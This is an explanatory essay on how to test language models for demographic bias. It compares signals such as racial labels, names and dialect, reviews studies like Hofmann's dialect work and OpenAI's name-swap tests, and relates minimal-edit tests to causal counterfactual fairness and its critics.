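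The same idea would help with *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which reports that adding a demographic prefix to medical questions changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%). An irrelevant prefix of the same length, such as how the patient travelled to the hospital, would show how many of those answers could have changed with any added sentence.

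## What a label, a name or a dialect conveys besides the attribute

Inserting "standing" shows how strongly a model reacts to an extra word, but not what "Black" conveys besides race. Every signal of race brings other information with it, whether a program, a person or a model writes the pair. The Ellis note could signal that the patient is Black in three ways:

| Signal | Wording in the note | What else it may convey |
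|---|---|---|
| Label | "54-year-old Black man" | The nurse thought his race worth mentioning |
| Name | "Jamal Ellis" | Social class, age or region |
| Dialect | He says "it been hurting since I got off" | Informality, education or region |

### Labels that writers usually leave out

In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) tested how racial labels affect sentiment classification. They filled three sets of templates with words for six groups to make 57,695 sentences. One set uses the Wikipedia job descriptions from Alnegheimish and colleagues, with a blank before the job title, as in "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". Kohankhaki and colleagues trained each of 11 models five times to classify sentiment. The largest model has 13 billion parameters.

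For each group, they took the share of positive or neutral sentences that a model wrongly called negative, and subtracted the average for all groups:

gap = error rate for the group − average error rate across the six groups.

If the six error rates are 18%, 16%, 12%, 10%, 9% and 7%, the average is 12% and the first group's gap is +6 points. A second gap covers sentences the model wrongly called positive, and for this gap a negative value is unfavourable.

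The models' errors were generally unfavorable to sentences about White people. On the set with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative sentences, most models wrongly called these sentences negative significantly more often than average, and every model wrongly called them positive significantly less often. On the job descriptions, which are all neutral, every model again wrongly called them positive significantly less often, but mainly RoBERTa and Llama-2 wrongly called them negative significantly more often. The gaps were smaller on the third set.

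Across all models and sets, the White group had the highest or lowest gap of the six groups in 58% of cases on the first measure and 100% on the second. By chance, any one group would have the highest or lowest gap a third of the time. Six models that classified the sentences from a prompt, without special training, showed a similar but less precise pattern.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that markedness, rather than bias, explains the models' apparent bias against White people. American writers tend to write "president" for a White president and "Black president" for a Black one, so "White president" is rare in the text that models learn from. The template therefore gives the model an unusual phrase for White people and a familiar one for Black people. Writers also tend to leave heterosexual people and men unlabelled, and sentences about them produced similar gaps, though fewer of the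 gaps for men were significant.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) had already noted similar signs in older models in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*. GPT-3's text about people labelled White generally had lower sentiment scores than its text about other groups, including Black people. The model's developers suggested that text with no stated race was a better guide to how it treats White people.

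Rarity alone doesn't explain the direction of the gaps. An unfamiliar phrase should cause more errors of both kinds, but the White sentences had more negative errors and fewer positive ones. Perhaps people write "White" mostly when they discuss racial conflict, so the word has taken on a negative tone. Markedness also doesn't explain why sentences about African Americans often had similar gaps, since writers do label that group. A real prejudice against one group could produce the same score as an odd label for the other.

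The result for White people may also depend on a single word. The sentence counts suggest that the templates used one term for White people, two for African Americans and three for American Indians. A quirk of the word "White" would then affect all three sets.

Kohankhaki and colleagues say that confirming the explanation would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group equally often, then repeating the test. If markedness is the cause, the White gap should shrink or disappear. They left this experiment to future work because it would take a lot of data and computing power.

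Newer models may be less affected. The gap between the highest and lowest groups on the first measure, averaged over the three sets, was 0.207 for Llama-2-13B and 0.020 for Llama-3-8B. But Llama-3-8B was also the most accurate of the trained models, and a model that makes few errors has less room for gaps between groups.

### A label compared with no label

Some tests compare a labelled text with the unlabelled original. In an October 2026 triage test, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* added one line of context, such as the child's race, to each of 352 emergency department cases involving children. It then compared the urgency levels the models assigned with and without the line. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such details.

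The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave identical answers in repeated runs, so random variation can't explain its changes. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages:

| Line added | Less urgent | More urgent | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 31 | 25 | 56 (15.9%) |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 37 | 30 | 67 (19.0%) |
| Speaks English | 50 | 17 | 67 (19.0%) |
| Needs an interpreter | 31 | 60 | 91 (25.9%) |
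| Arrived on a weekday in the daytime | 58 | 12 | 70 (19.9%) |

Stating that a child arrived on a weekday changed slightly more answers than stating that the child was Black, and stating that the child was White changed nearly as many. A tester who saw only the second row would miss this and might report that race changes the urgency level of one Black child in five.

This comparison isn't a symmetric swap, because only one of the two texts has the extra line. In terms of average scores, and assuming the effects add up, the comparison measures

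labelled − unlabelled = effect of any extra line + effect of mentioning race + effect of the particular race.

When both texts have a label, the first two parts cancel. The label "White" shifted a net six children toward less urgent care and "Non-Hispanic Black" shifted a net seven, a difference of one child in 352.

The totals don't show how often the "White" and "Black" versions of the same case received different answers. The number could be as low as 11 of the 352 pairs (3%) if the model changed its answers on mostly the same cases in both versions, or as high as 123 (35%) if the cases were entirely different. Comparing the two labelled versions directly would settle this.

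The language lines show a much clearer difference. The "English" line moved a net 33 children toward less urgent care, while the line about needing an interpreter moved 29 toward more urgent care. That could reflect reasonable caution, since a nurse may learn less from a family she can't easily talk to.

### Names and social class

Indicating race with a name avoids the odd phrase "a White man", and most documents about people already contain names. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit of employers, 9.65% of applications with distinctively White names received callbacks, compared with 6.45% of those with distinctively Black names. But employers may have inferred class as well as race from the names.

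In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked survey respondents which race they associated with various names. They were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was one that highly educated mothers tend to choose, such as Jalen or Nia, than if it was more common among less educated mothers, such as DaShawn or Tanisha. So the names that signal race most clearly may also signal a poorer background.

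Matching names on class therefore has a cost. Suppose a model scores patients it takes to be Black 0.05 lower than those it takes to be White, and class has no effect. If it recognises "DaShawn" as a Black name 95% of the time and "Jalen" 60% of the time, and otherwise takes the patient to be White, the measured gaps are

0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048 and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030.

If results differ between names, a tester might attribute the difference to class when the model simply missed the weaker racial signal more often. She needs to know how clearly each name conveys race before she can compare the results.

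### Changing the user's name in a chat

A user's name can also affect how a chatbot treats them. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025; first released by OpenAI in 2024) replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations with different user names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats, usually because its memory feature had stored one.

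One message asked ChatGPT for five simple projects for "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. Only the name changed, so nobody had to rewrite the message. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time with the name Anthony, but only about half the time with Ashley.

Because ChatGPT's answers vary, a stereotyped pair can arise by chance. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse cases:

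net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit it in reverse.

If both names receive each kind of project half the time, 25% of pairs fit the stereotype and 25% reverse it, so the net rate is zero. For Anthony and Ashley, the net rate is roughly 0.50 × 0.95 − 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.45, assuming a rater considers every such difference harmful.

GPT-4o rated the pairs without being told which answer went with which name. An earlier rating prompt included this information, and the model labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. For GPT-4o mini, the average rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 1% in each of nine subject areas. Of the tasks, story writing produced the most harmful stereotypes. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race in 100,000 chats.

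The results for race are less certain than those for gender. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and White users, 0.67 for Black and White users, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White users. A low rate of racial stereotypes may therefore partly reflect stereotypes that GPT-4o missed or rated differently than people did.

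The study used many names for each group, so a single unusual name had little effect on the averages. If the groups' names also differed in the class or age associated with them, that difference would still affect the averages. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* lists further limits: many users never share a name, and the test covered mainly English chats, two genders and common US names.

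OpenAI still used a version of the test in 2026, for GPT-5.6. The user gives a name in the first message and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. The test has more than 600 prompts but compares only male and female names, and the rater is still GPT-4o. It uses prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown a rate of bias about ten times as high as in ordinary use, so OpenAI divides each model's score by ten. That correction may not suit a newer model, which could be biased on different prompts.

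### Dialect

A name swap keeps the user's message the same, but real users from different groups also write differently and about different things. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect how a chatbot responds to those differences. A dialect test can detect some of those responses because it varies the message.

In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues ran such a test with about 2,000 tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and versions that people had written in Standard American English. In one pair, "I be so happy" becomes "I am so happy". They showed a model one text at a time and asked about the writer without mentioning race.

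The models linked the African American English texts with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs than the Standard American English texts. In imaginary criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. In imaginary murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

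When Hofmann and colleagues used the label "Black" instead, the models described people much more positively. A test based only on labels would have missed the prejudice that the dialect revealed. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the percentages are a poor guide to models in late 2026, but the contrast is still a reason to test more than one signal.

A dialect pair changes several features together, though. The Standard English version of the same tweet also replaces "cus" with "because" and "feelin" with "feel". A model might associate the original spellings with carelessness or informality, and respond the same way to anyone who uses them. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects and other departures from Standard English, and concluded that a general bias against such text didn't fully explain their results. They also inserted single features of African American English,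 such as "be" for something that happens regularly, to check whether grammar alone had an effect.

Programs can change a text's dialect by applying grammatical rules. *Multi-VALUE*, which Ziems and colleagues released in 2023, covers 189 grammatical features in 50 varieties of English. Such a program lets a tester change one feature without changing the spelling. But speakers don't use a feature everywhere the grammar allows it, so a program that does may produce a caricature. Human translations usually read better but can change spelling, slang and tone. A language model could add stereotyped slang, so speakers of the dialect should check its versions.

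In a triage note, dialect would normally appear only where the nurse quotes the patient. If the tester rewrote the whole note in African American English, the model might respond to the nurse's unusual choice of dialect rather than to the patient's race.

### Designs that help

Testing with several signals shows whether a result depends on one of them. If a model scores Black patients lower with a label, with a name and with a quotation in dialect, an odd phrase such as "a White man" can't fully explain the gap. If the three results differ, as the label and dialect results did in the test by Hofmann and colleagues, the tester should report them separately.

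Combining signals in one text makes the attribute clearer but mixes their effects. Rozado (2026) gave models pairs of candidates and signalled gender with both a stated gender and a matching name. For promotions, university places and loans, most models chose women slightly more often. A tester can't tell from the combined version which signal mattered, so they should also run versions with only one signal.

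*Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) shows that measured bias can depend on what the prompt includes. None of its six models treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt contained all the information, but three of them, including GPT-5, did when the prompt was set up differently. GPT-4o favoured claimants whose gender was "Not Specified" by $128 to $288 when the prompt included a name, but favoured non-binary claimants when the name was missing.

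Testers should pretest names before using them. They can take candidates from birth records, which sometimes include the mother's education, and ask people what race, class and age each name suggests. They should also ask the tested model the same questions in a separate session, because its associations may differ from people's. They can then choose names that convey race about equally clearly and differ little in class or age.

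They also need many names for each group. Suppose the average score varies from name to name within a group with a standard deviation of 0.04. With k names per group, this adds

√(2 × 0.04²/k)

to the standard error of the difference between groups. Two names per group add 0.04, and 40 add about 0.009. Sending thousands of notes with the same two names wouldn't reduce this part of the error.

For labels, Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding an unmarked control, such as "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO". An invented set of average urgency scores shows how to use it:

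| Version of the note | Score |
|---|---|
| "54-year-old man" | 0.80 |
| "54-year-old White man" | 0.76 |
| "54-year-old Black man" | 0.74 |

Mentioning race lowers the score by at least 0.04, while the two labels differ by only 0.02. But the unmarked note doesn't represent a White patient, and the model may treat it as some mixture of groups that is hard to identify. Writing "race not specified" wouldn't solve this, because that phrase is also a label, as GPT-4o's response to "Not Specified" claimants suggests.

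The relevant difference also depends on how the hospital writes its notes. If its nurses record race for every patient, it is 0.02. If they write "Black" but leave out "White", Black patients lose 0.06 compared with White patients, though most of that loss comes from mentioning race at all.

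## Which fairness claims each method can support

How a tester signals race in a note determines only which words differ between the two versions. But a person who had grown up in another racial group might have had a different job, address or medical history, and therefore a different note.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a definition that takes those differences into account. Under this definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that follows from belonging to that group.

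### What the causal definition requires

A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person,

P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other group a′. The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the sensitive attribute, a is the person's actual group and a′ is a different one;
- X is everything else on record about the person, and x is what the record contains;
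- U is the set of unrecorded background factors that A does not influence;
- Ŷ is the model's output;
- A←a′ means setting A to a′ and letting everything that depends on A change with it.

Both sides have the same condition after the bar because they describe the same person. To work out the right-hand side, the tester infers the person's background factors U from the record, sets A to the new group, and recalculates the rest of the record before running the model on it.

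A diagram for a job applicant shows what can change:

```
background (U) ──→ work history (X) ──→ score (Ŷ)
                          ↑                 ↑
                     gender (A) ──→ name, pronouns (S)
```

Gender can affect the score directly, through the name and pronouns, or indirectly, through the work history. The causal definition of fairness requires the total effect, which combines both, to be zero for each person. A minimal edit changes the name and pronouns but keeps the work history, so it measures only the direct effect.

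The two effects can differ greatly. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to departments with few places, and it vanished when applicants were compared within departments. A test that changed only the sex on each form would have kept the department the same, so it would probably have found little difference.

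Whether the route through departments is unfair is a separate question. Under some versions of the definition, the modeller can declare certain routes acceptable, and only the other routes must have no effect. A hospital would need such a version if a patient's sex changes the medical risk that a symptom indicates.

### How the two tests can disagree

Suppose that, in an invented labour market, being a woman costs every applicant two years of work experience. Then X = U − 2A, where A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and U is the experience she would otherwise have. A woman with six years on her record has U = 8, so as a man she would have had eight years. Two screening models score her like this:

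| Screening model | Woman, 6 years | Minimal edit: man, 6 years | Causal counterfactual: man, 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score = years | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Score = years, plus 2 for women | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The model that ignores gender passes the minimal-edit test but fails the causal definition, and the model that makes up for the lost years does the reverse. Kusner and colleagues use the same kind of equation to show that a counterfactually fair model can give different predictions for two people with identical records who belong to different groups.

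They also give an example in which ignoring race causes unfairness. An insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. People of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A model that uses only the car's colour overcharges people of that race. A simple linear model that also uses race can separate the two reasons for buying a red car and charge only for aggression.

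A minimal-edit test cannot prove counterfactual fairness, and it cannot disprove it without an account of how the attribute shaped the rest of the record. A shift in a language model's output after an edit is still a reason for concern, because the model is unlikely to have learned exactly the right correction for past disadvantage.

### When a rewrite changes more than the attribute

One could try to supply that account by having a language model change the facts that depend on the attribute. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) compared this approach with a plain swap in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, using tables of facts instead of prose. One dataset covers young children who may have a urinary tract infection, and the other covers defendants who may reoffend.

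The researchers made one set of pairs by changing only the race field. For the other set, they gave each record to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and asked what the record would look like if the person's race were different. They told the model to avoid stereotypes and to change other facts only if race could plausibly have caused them, but they gave it no causal rules.

Anderson and colleagues then used an algorithm to estimate from the data which facts depend on which others. In the infection data, 31.9% of the model's counterfactuals violated these dependencies, and in the reoffending data, 22.8% did. Discarding them left 271 infection pairs and 2,853 reoffending pairs.

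A counterfactual can pass this filter and still be wrong. The algorithm assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes, but a linear model suits the infection data poorly because all seven facts in it are binary. Anderson and colleagues treat the filter as a practical substitute for knowing the causal structure, not as proof of it.

They measured bias as the average absolute change in the predicted probability and called it the total effect for both sets of pairs. In the diagram's terms, the race-only pairs measure a direct effect, while the other pairs measure a total effect under whatever causal assumptions Llama 3 applied.

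They also used each set to reduce bias, by shifting the prediction model's internal state away from a direction associated with race:

| Pairs used | Change in measured race effect, four tests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Race field only | Fell by 0.089 to 0.154 in three, rose by 0.165 in one | Fell by 0.010 to 0.055 |
| Other facts may change | Fell by 0.018 to 0.088 in all four | Unchanged in two, fell by 0.006 and 0.020 in the others |

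Anderson and colleagues suggest that changing race alone can create unrealistic records, and that the correction therefore removes more than race. That is plausible, but the sets also differ in size and filtering, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama 3's counterfactuals are closer to the truth.

### Error or better counterfactual?

Suppose a tester asks a model to rewrite a man's job application as a woman's, and the model also changes the occupation from engineer to nurse. If the test measures the direct effect of gender, the tester should discard the pair because the change of occupation is off-target. In a test of the total effect, some change of occupation might be right, but only if the model has several facts about this applicant.

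A model that changes a person's gender in a text has to identify which other facts gender influenced. The same problem arises with race in the reoffending data, which include the number of earlier offences. If a model lowers that number when it changes a defendant's race, it may be correcting for unequal policing or repeating a stereotype about crime. The edited record is the same either way, and telling the model to avoid stereotypes doesn't show which of the two it did.

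A counterfactual rewrite also has to reflect how much gender affected this particular person. In the invented labour market, men average eight years of experience and women six, because gender makes a two-year difference for each person. A man with 12 years would therefore have had ten as a woman. A rewrite that gives him the average woman's six years also removes four years that had nothing to do with gender. Replacing "engineer" with "nurse" because most nurses are women makes the same mistake, since it describes a typical member of the other group instead of the same person.

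The tester must also say when the change takes place. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, points out that asking whether an employer discriminated last week is different from asking what would have happened if the candidate had lived their whole life as another race. With a different life, the candidate might never have applied.

Counterfactual claims about individuals rest on assumptions that data alone can't fully test. Suppose half of all men and half of all women have a degree. Gender may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have reversed the outcome for everyone, so that each woman with a degree would have lacked one as a man, and each woman without one would have had one. Both accounts predict the same percentages, even in an imaginary experiment that assigned gender at random, because no one's outcome can be observed under both genders.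 Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally untestable and should be treated as provisional conjectures.

A model rewrite that changes a person's history is a better counterfactual only if someone can defend the causal assumptions behind it. The tester should write down those assumptions first, then specify in the prompt which facts to change and by how much. Otherwise the test measures how the model under test responds to assumptions about society that the rewriting model introduced.

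### The objection that race and sex cannot vary alone

Some critics object to asking how a person would be treated if only their race were different. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that race consists of social relations and meanings that affect schooling, housing, medical care and how others interpret what a person does, so it cannot be switched while the person stays the same. She argues that treating race as a separate cause reduces it to its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name.

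Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct the objection at causal diagrams like the one above. Such diagrams assume modularity, which means that a modeller can change one arrow without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and believing in the Resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, and if all Catholics gave up both, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. A diagram might show Catholicism causing both, but nobody can hold them fixed and measure the effect of Catholicism on its own.

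They argue that sex works in the same way. The association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, and it helps explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. If an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, the decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it isn't as serious a wrong because earlobes aren't tied to a wider pattern of disadvantage. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reviews work in philosophy and social science and also concludes that social categories mostly can't be varied in the way these methods require.

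Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this complaint. They think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and they treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes that might be possible one at a time but not together. This defends the use of causal language but doesn't answer the complaint that the meaning of each change depends on the others.

The objection also applies to minimal edits. Suppose two job applications differ only in the applicant's gender, and both mention five years spent raising children. An employer may find this ordinary for a woman and surprising for a man, and so infer different things from the same words.

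*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) gives a similar example with prosecutors. Two arrest files, one for a Black person and one for a white person, show no earlier arrests. A prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may count the clean record more strongly in the Black person's favor. If prosecutors then charged white people more often, this would show discrimination against white people only if people with equal arrest records deserve equal treatment. Deciding what to hold equal is therefore partly a moral choice, and the tester should state it.

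The objection is a serious problem for anyone who says a test has isolated "race and nothing else", but it doesn't affect the finding that a model gave a lower score after a name changed, which is true whatever race is. Kohler-Hausmann herself calls audits of employers valuable. She thinks they reveal discrimination because people share the view that equally qualified applicants deserve the same response. Weinberger agrees that an experiment can't explain why race merits special protection, but argues that it can still detect discrimination.

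### Varying the signal, or one part of race

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) shifts the question from a person's actual race to the race that a decision-maker perceives. The experiment then changes what the decision-maker perceives at a particular moment, and the facts already in the file can stay fixed.

Counterfactual testing works even better for language models than for people, because a model that keeps no memory can judge both versions of the same file without the first judgment affecting the second.

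However, Greiner and Rubin assume that how the decision-maker learns a person's race does not affect the decision, and this assumption often fails. In the dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues, the label "Black" and African American English had opposite effects on how models described people, so "perceived race" was not a single treatment. Weinberger prefers to say that the experimenter manipulates a signal, so a tester also does not have to establish what a model perceives.

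The reply therefore gives "this signal changed this decision" a precise meaning, but deliberately leaves out whatever happened earlier. If a patient's notes are sparse because doctors took her less seriously for years, a test that holds the notes fixed will not count that disadvantage.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements, such as name, neighbourhood and dialect, and studying those that researchers can vary. A tester following this approach would report an effect of a name or an address instead of an effect of race.

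Kohler-Hausmann replies that removing one element of the bundle may change what the others mean. A tester can partly check for this by comparing four versions of an application: the original, one with a changed name, one with a changed neighbourhood, and one with both changed. Suppose the name alone lowers the score by 0.01, the neighbourhood alone by 0.02, and both together by 0.07. The separate effects add up to only 0.03, so the other 0.04, more than half of the drop, comes from the combination.

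The four versions measure that combination, but they don't show how much of it counts as race. Weinberger adds that a name is better understood as a proxy for race than as a part of it. Dividing race into elements supports accurate claims about each element and the combinations tested, but not about race as a whole.

### Four claims in order of strength

Testers often move from a changed answer to a statement about fairness without saying how much they have added along the way. Four claims need to be kept apart:

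| Claim | What it says | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | This edit changed this answer | A list of every changed word, and repeated runs of both versions |
| More than rewording | The change exceeds that from neutral rewording | Matched paraphrases of many texts |
| Consistent shift | The signal moves decisions in one direction across realistic inputs | A sample of real documents, several forms of the signal, and signed differences with a margin of error |
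| Counterfactual fairness | No decision would have differed had the person belonged to another group | A defensible causal model, and equality for everyone it covers |

Even showing that a model's answer changed can take many runs. If a model calls Mr Ellis urgent in 50% of runs and Ms Ellis in 40%, a tester needs nearly 400 runs of each note for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model always gives the same answer to the same note, one run of each is enough.

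The claims in this order do not always build on one another, because a model can show a consistent shift even when a gender swap changes no more answers than a paraphrase does.

Counterfactual fairness also differs from the other three claims because it requires that no effect exist for anyone, by any route. The others are claims that an effect exists, which a good sample can show.

### What each method adds

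Templates and word-list swaps give the clearest evidence that a swap changed the model's answer, because the tester knows every word that differs. She can also reword the templates to compare this effect with the model's ordinary sensitivity to wording. To claim a consistent shift in a hospital or a company, she needs many templates and several demographic signals. She also needs to check that the result holds on that organisation's real documents, because otherwise the claim covers only the templates.

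Human edits of real documents are a better starting point for claims about deployment. They can support a claim that model output shifts consistently if the documents are a fair sample, the editors leave few errors, and there are enough pairs to show a direction. The claim doesn't cover documents that the editors rejected. To compare the shift with the effect of rewording alone, people can write matched paraphrases of the same documents.

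If an answer changes after a free model rewrite, that alone shows only that the rewrite as a whole had an effect. The tester can attribute the change to the signal if she checks that nothing else of substance changed, or limits the model to a list of replacements. The same model should write the paraphrases, so that both sets of texts share its style. To claim a consistent shift, she also has to check that the men's and women's versions don't differ systematically in other ways, and estimate the remaining error from a sample of human edits.

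| Method | Changed answer | More than rewording | Consistent shift | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template or word-list swap | Yes, if the pair makes sense | With reworded templates | With varied templates and a check on real documents | No |
| Human edit | Yes, after checking the edit | With paraphrases of matched size | With enough pairs from a fair sample | No |
| Model rewrite | Yes, after checking for off-target changes | With paraphrases by the same model | With checks for differences between groups and a human-edited sample | No, though it can help estimate total effects under a stated causal model |

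For the causal question, a tester with a causal model can use a language model to carry changes through a whole document faster than a person could. These include changes to job titles, dates and the sentences that refer to them. With either method, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the causal model.

### Why passing a test does not prove counterfactual fairness

If a model gives the same answer to both versions in all 1,000 pairs, and the pairs are a random sample of real cases, the true flip rate is probably below about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that limit, a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients a year would still have about 300 changed decisions. The model's scores may also differ between versions without crossing the threshold that would change its answer.

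The limit of 0.3% applies only to the kind of request the tester sampled. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted outputs that contained stereotyped words. They set the alarm threshold for an audit at 5%. All four groups exceeded it in story continuations, but none did in memos from a human resources department.

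Those figures are rates within each group, so they don't show that the model treated the groups differently. But they illustrate how a model could pass a test that used only memos and fail one that used only stories. Adding more memos to the first test wouldn't reveal the problem.

Minimal edits cannot measure the total effect, even in a test that covers every possible request. Measuring it requires a causal model, and the fairness verdict depends on that model. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) makes this dependence explicit by defining fairness relative to the true causal model of the world, which the modeller can only try to approximate.

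Kusner and colleagues' experiment illustrates how a fairness verdict can depend on the assumed causal diagram. They predicted the first-year grades of US law students from a survey of 21,790 people, assuming that race, sex and an unobserved level of knowledge influence earlier grades and entrance scores. Under that assumption, even a model that did not use race as an input gave different predictions when they simulated a change of race. The same model looked nearly fair with respect to sex because the estimated links from sex to grades and scores were weak. A tester can at least repeat the analysis under several plausible diagrams and report where the conclusions differ.

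A developer can also try to design a model to be counterfactually fair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains that a model meets this definition if it uses only information that the attribute does not cause. This approach also relies on a causal diagram, but it doesn't require testing every case. It makes the model somewhat less accurate. In the law school experiment, the typical error was 0.873 for a model that used all the information, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two models built to be fair.

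A language model that reads a whole document rarely meets this condition. In the Ellis note, gender determines the title and pronouns, and could have influenced the patient's job, his marriage and how the nurse described his pain. Removing all these details would leave little more than his age.
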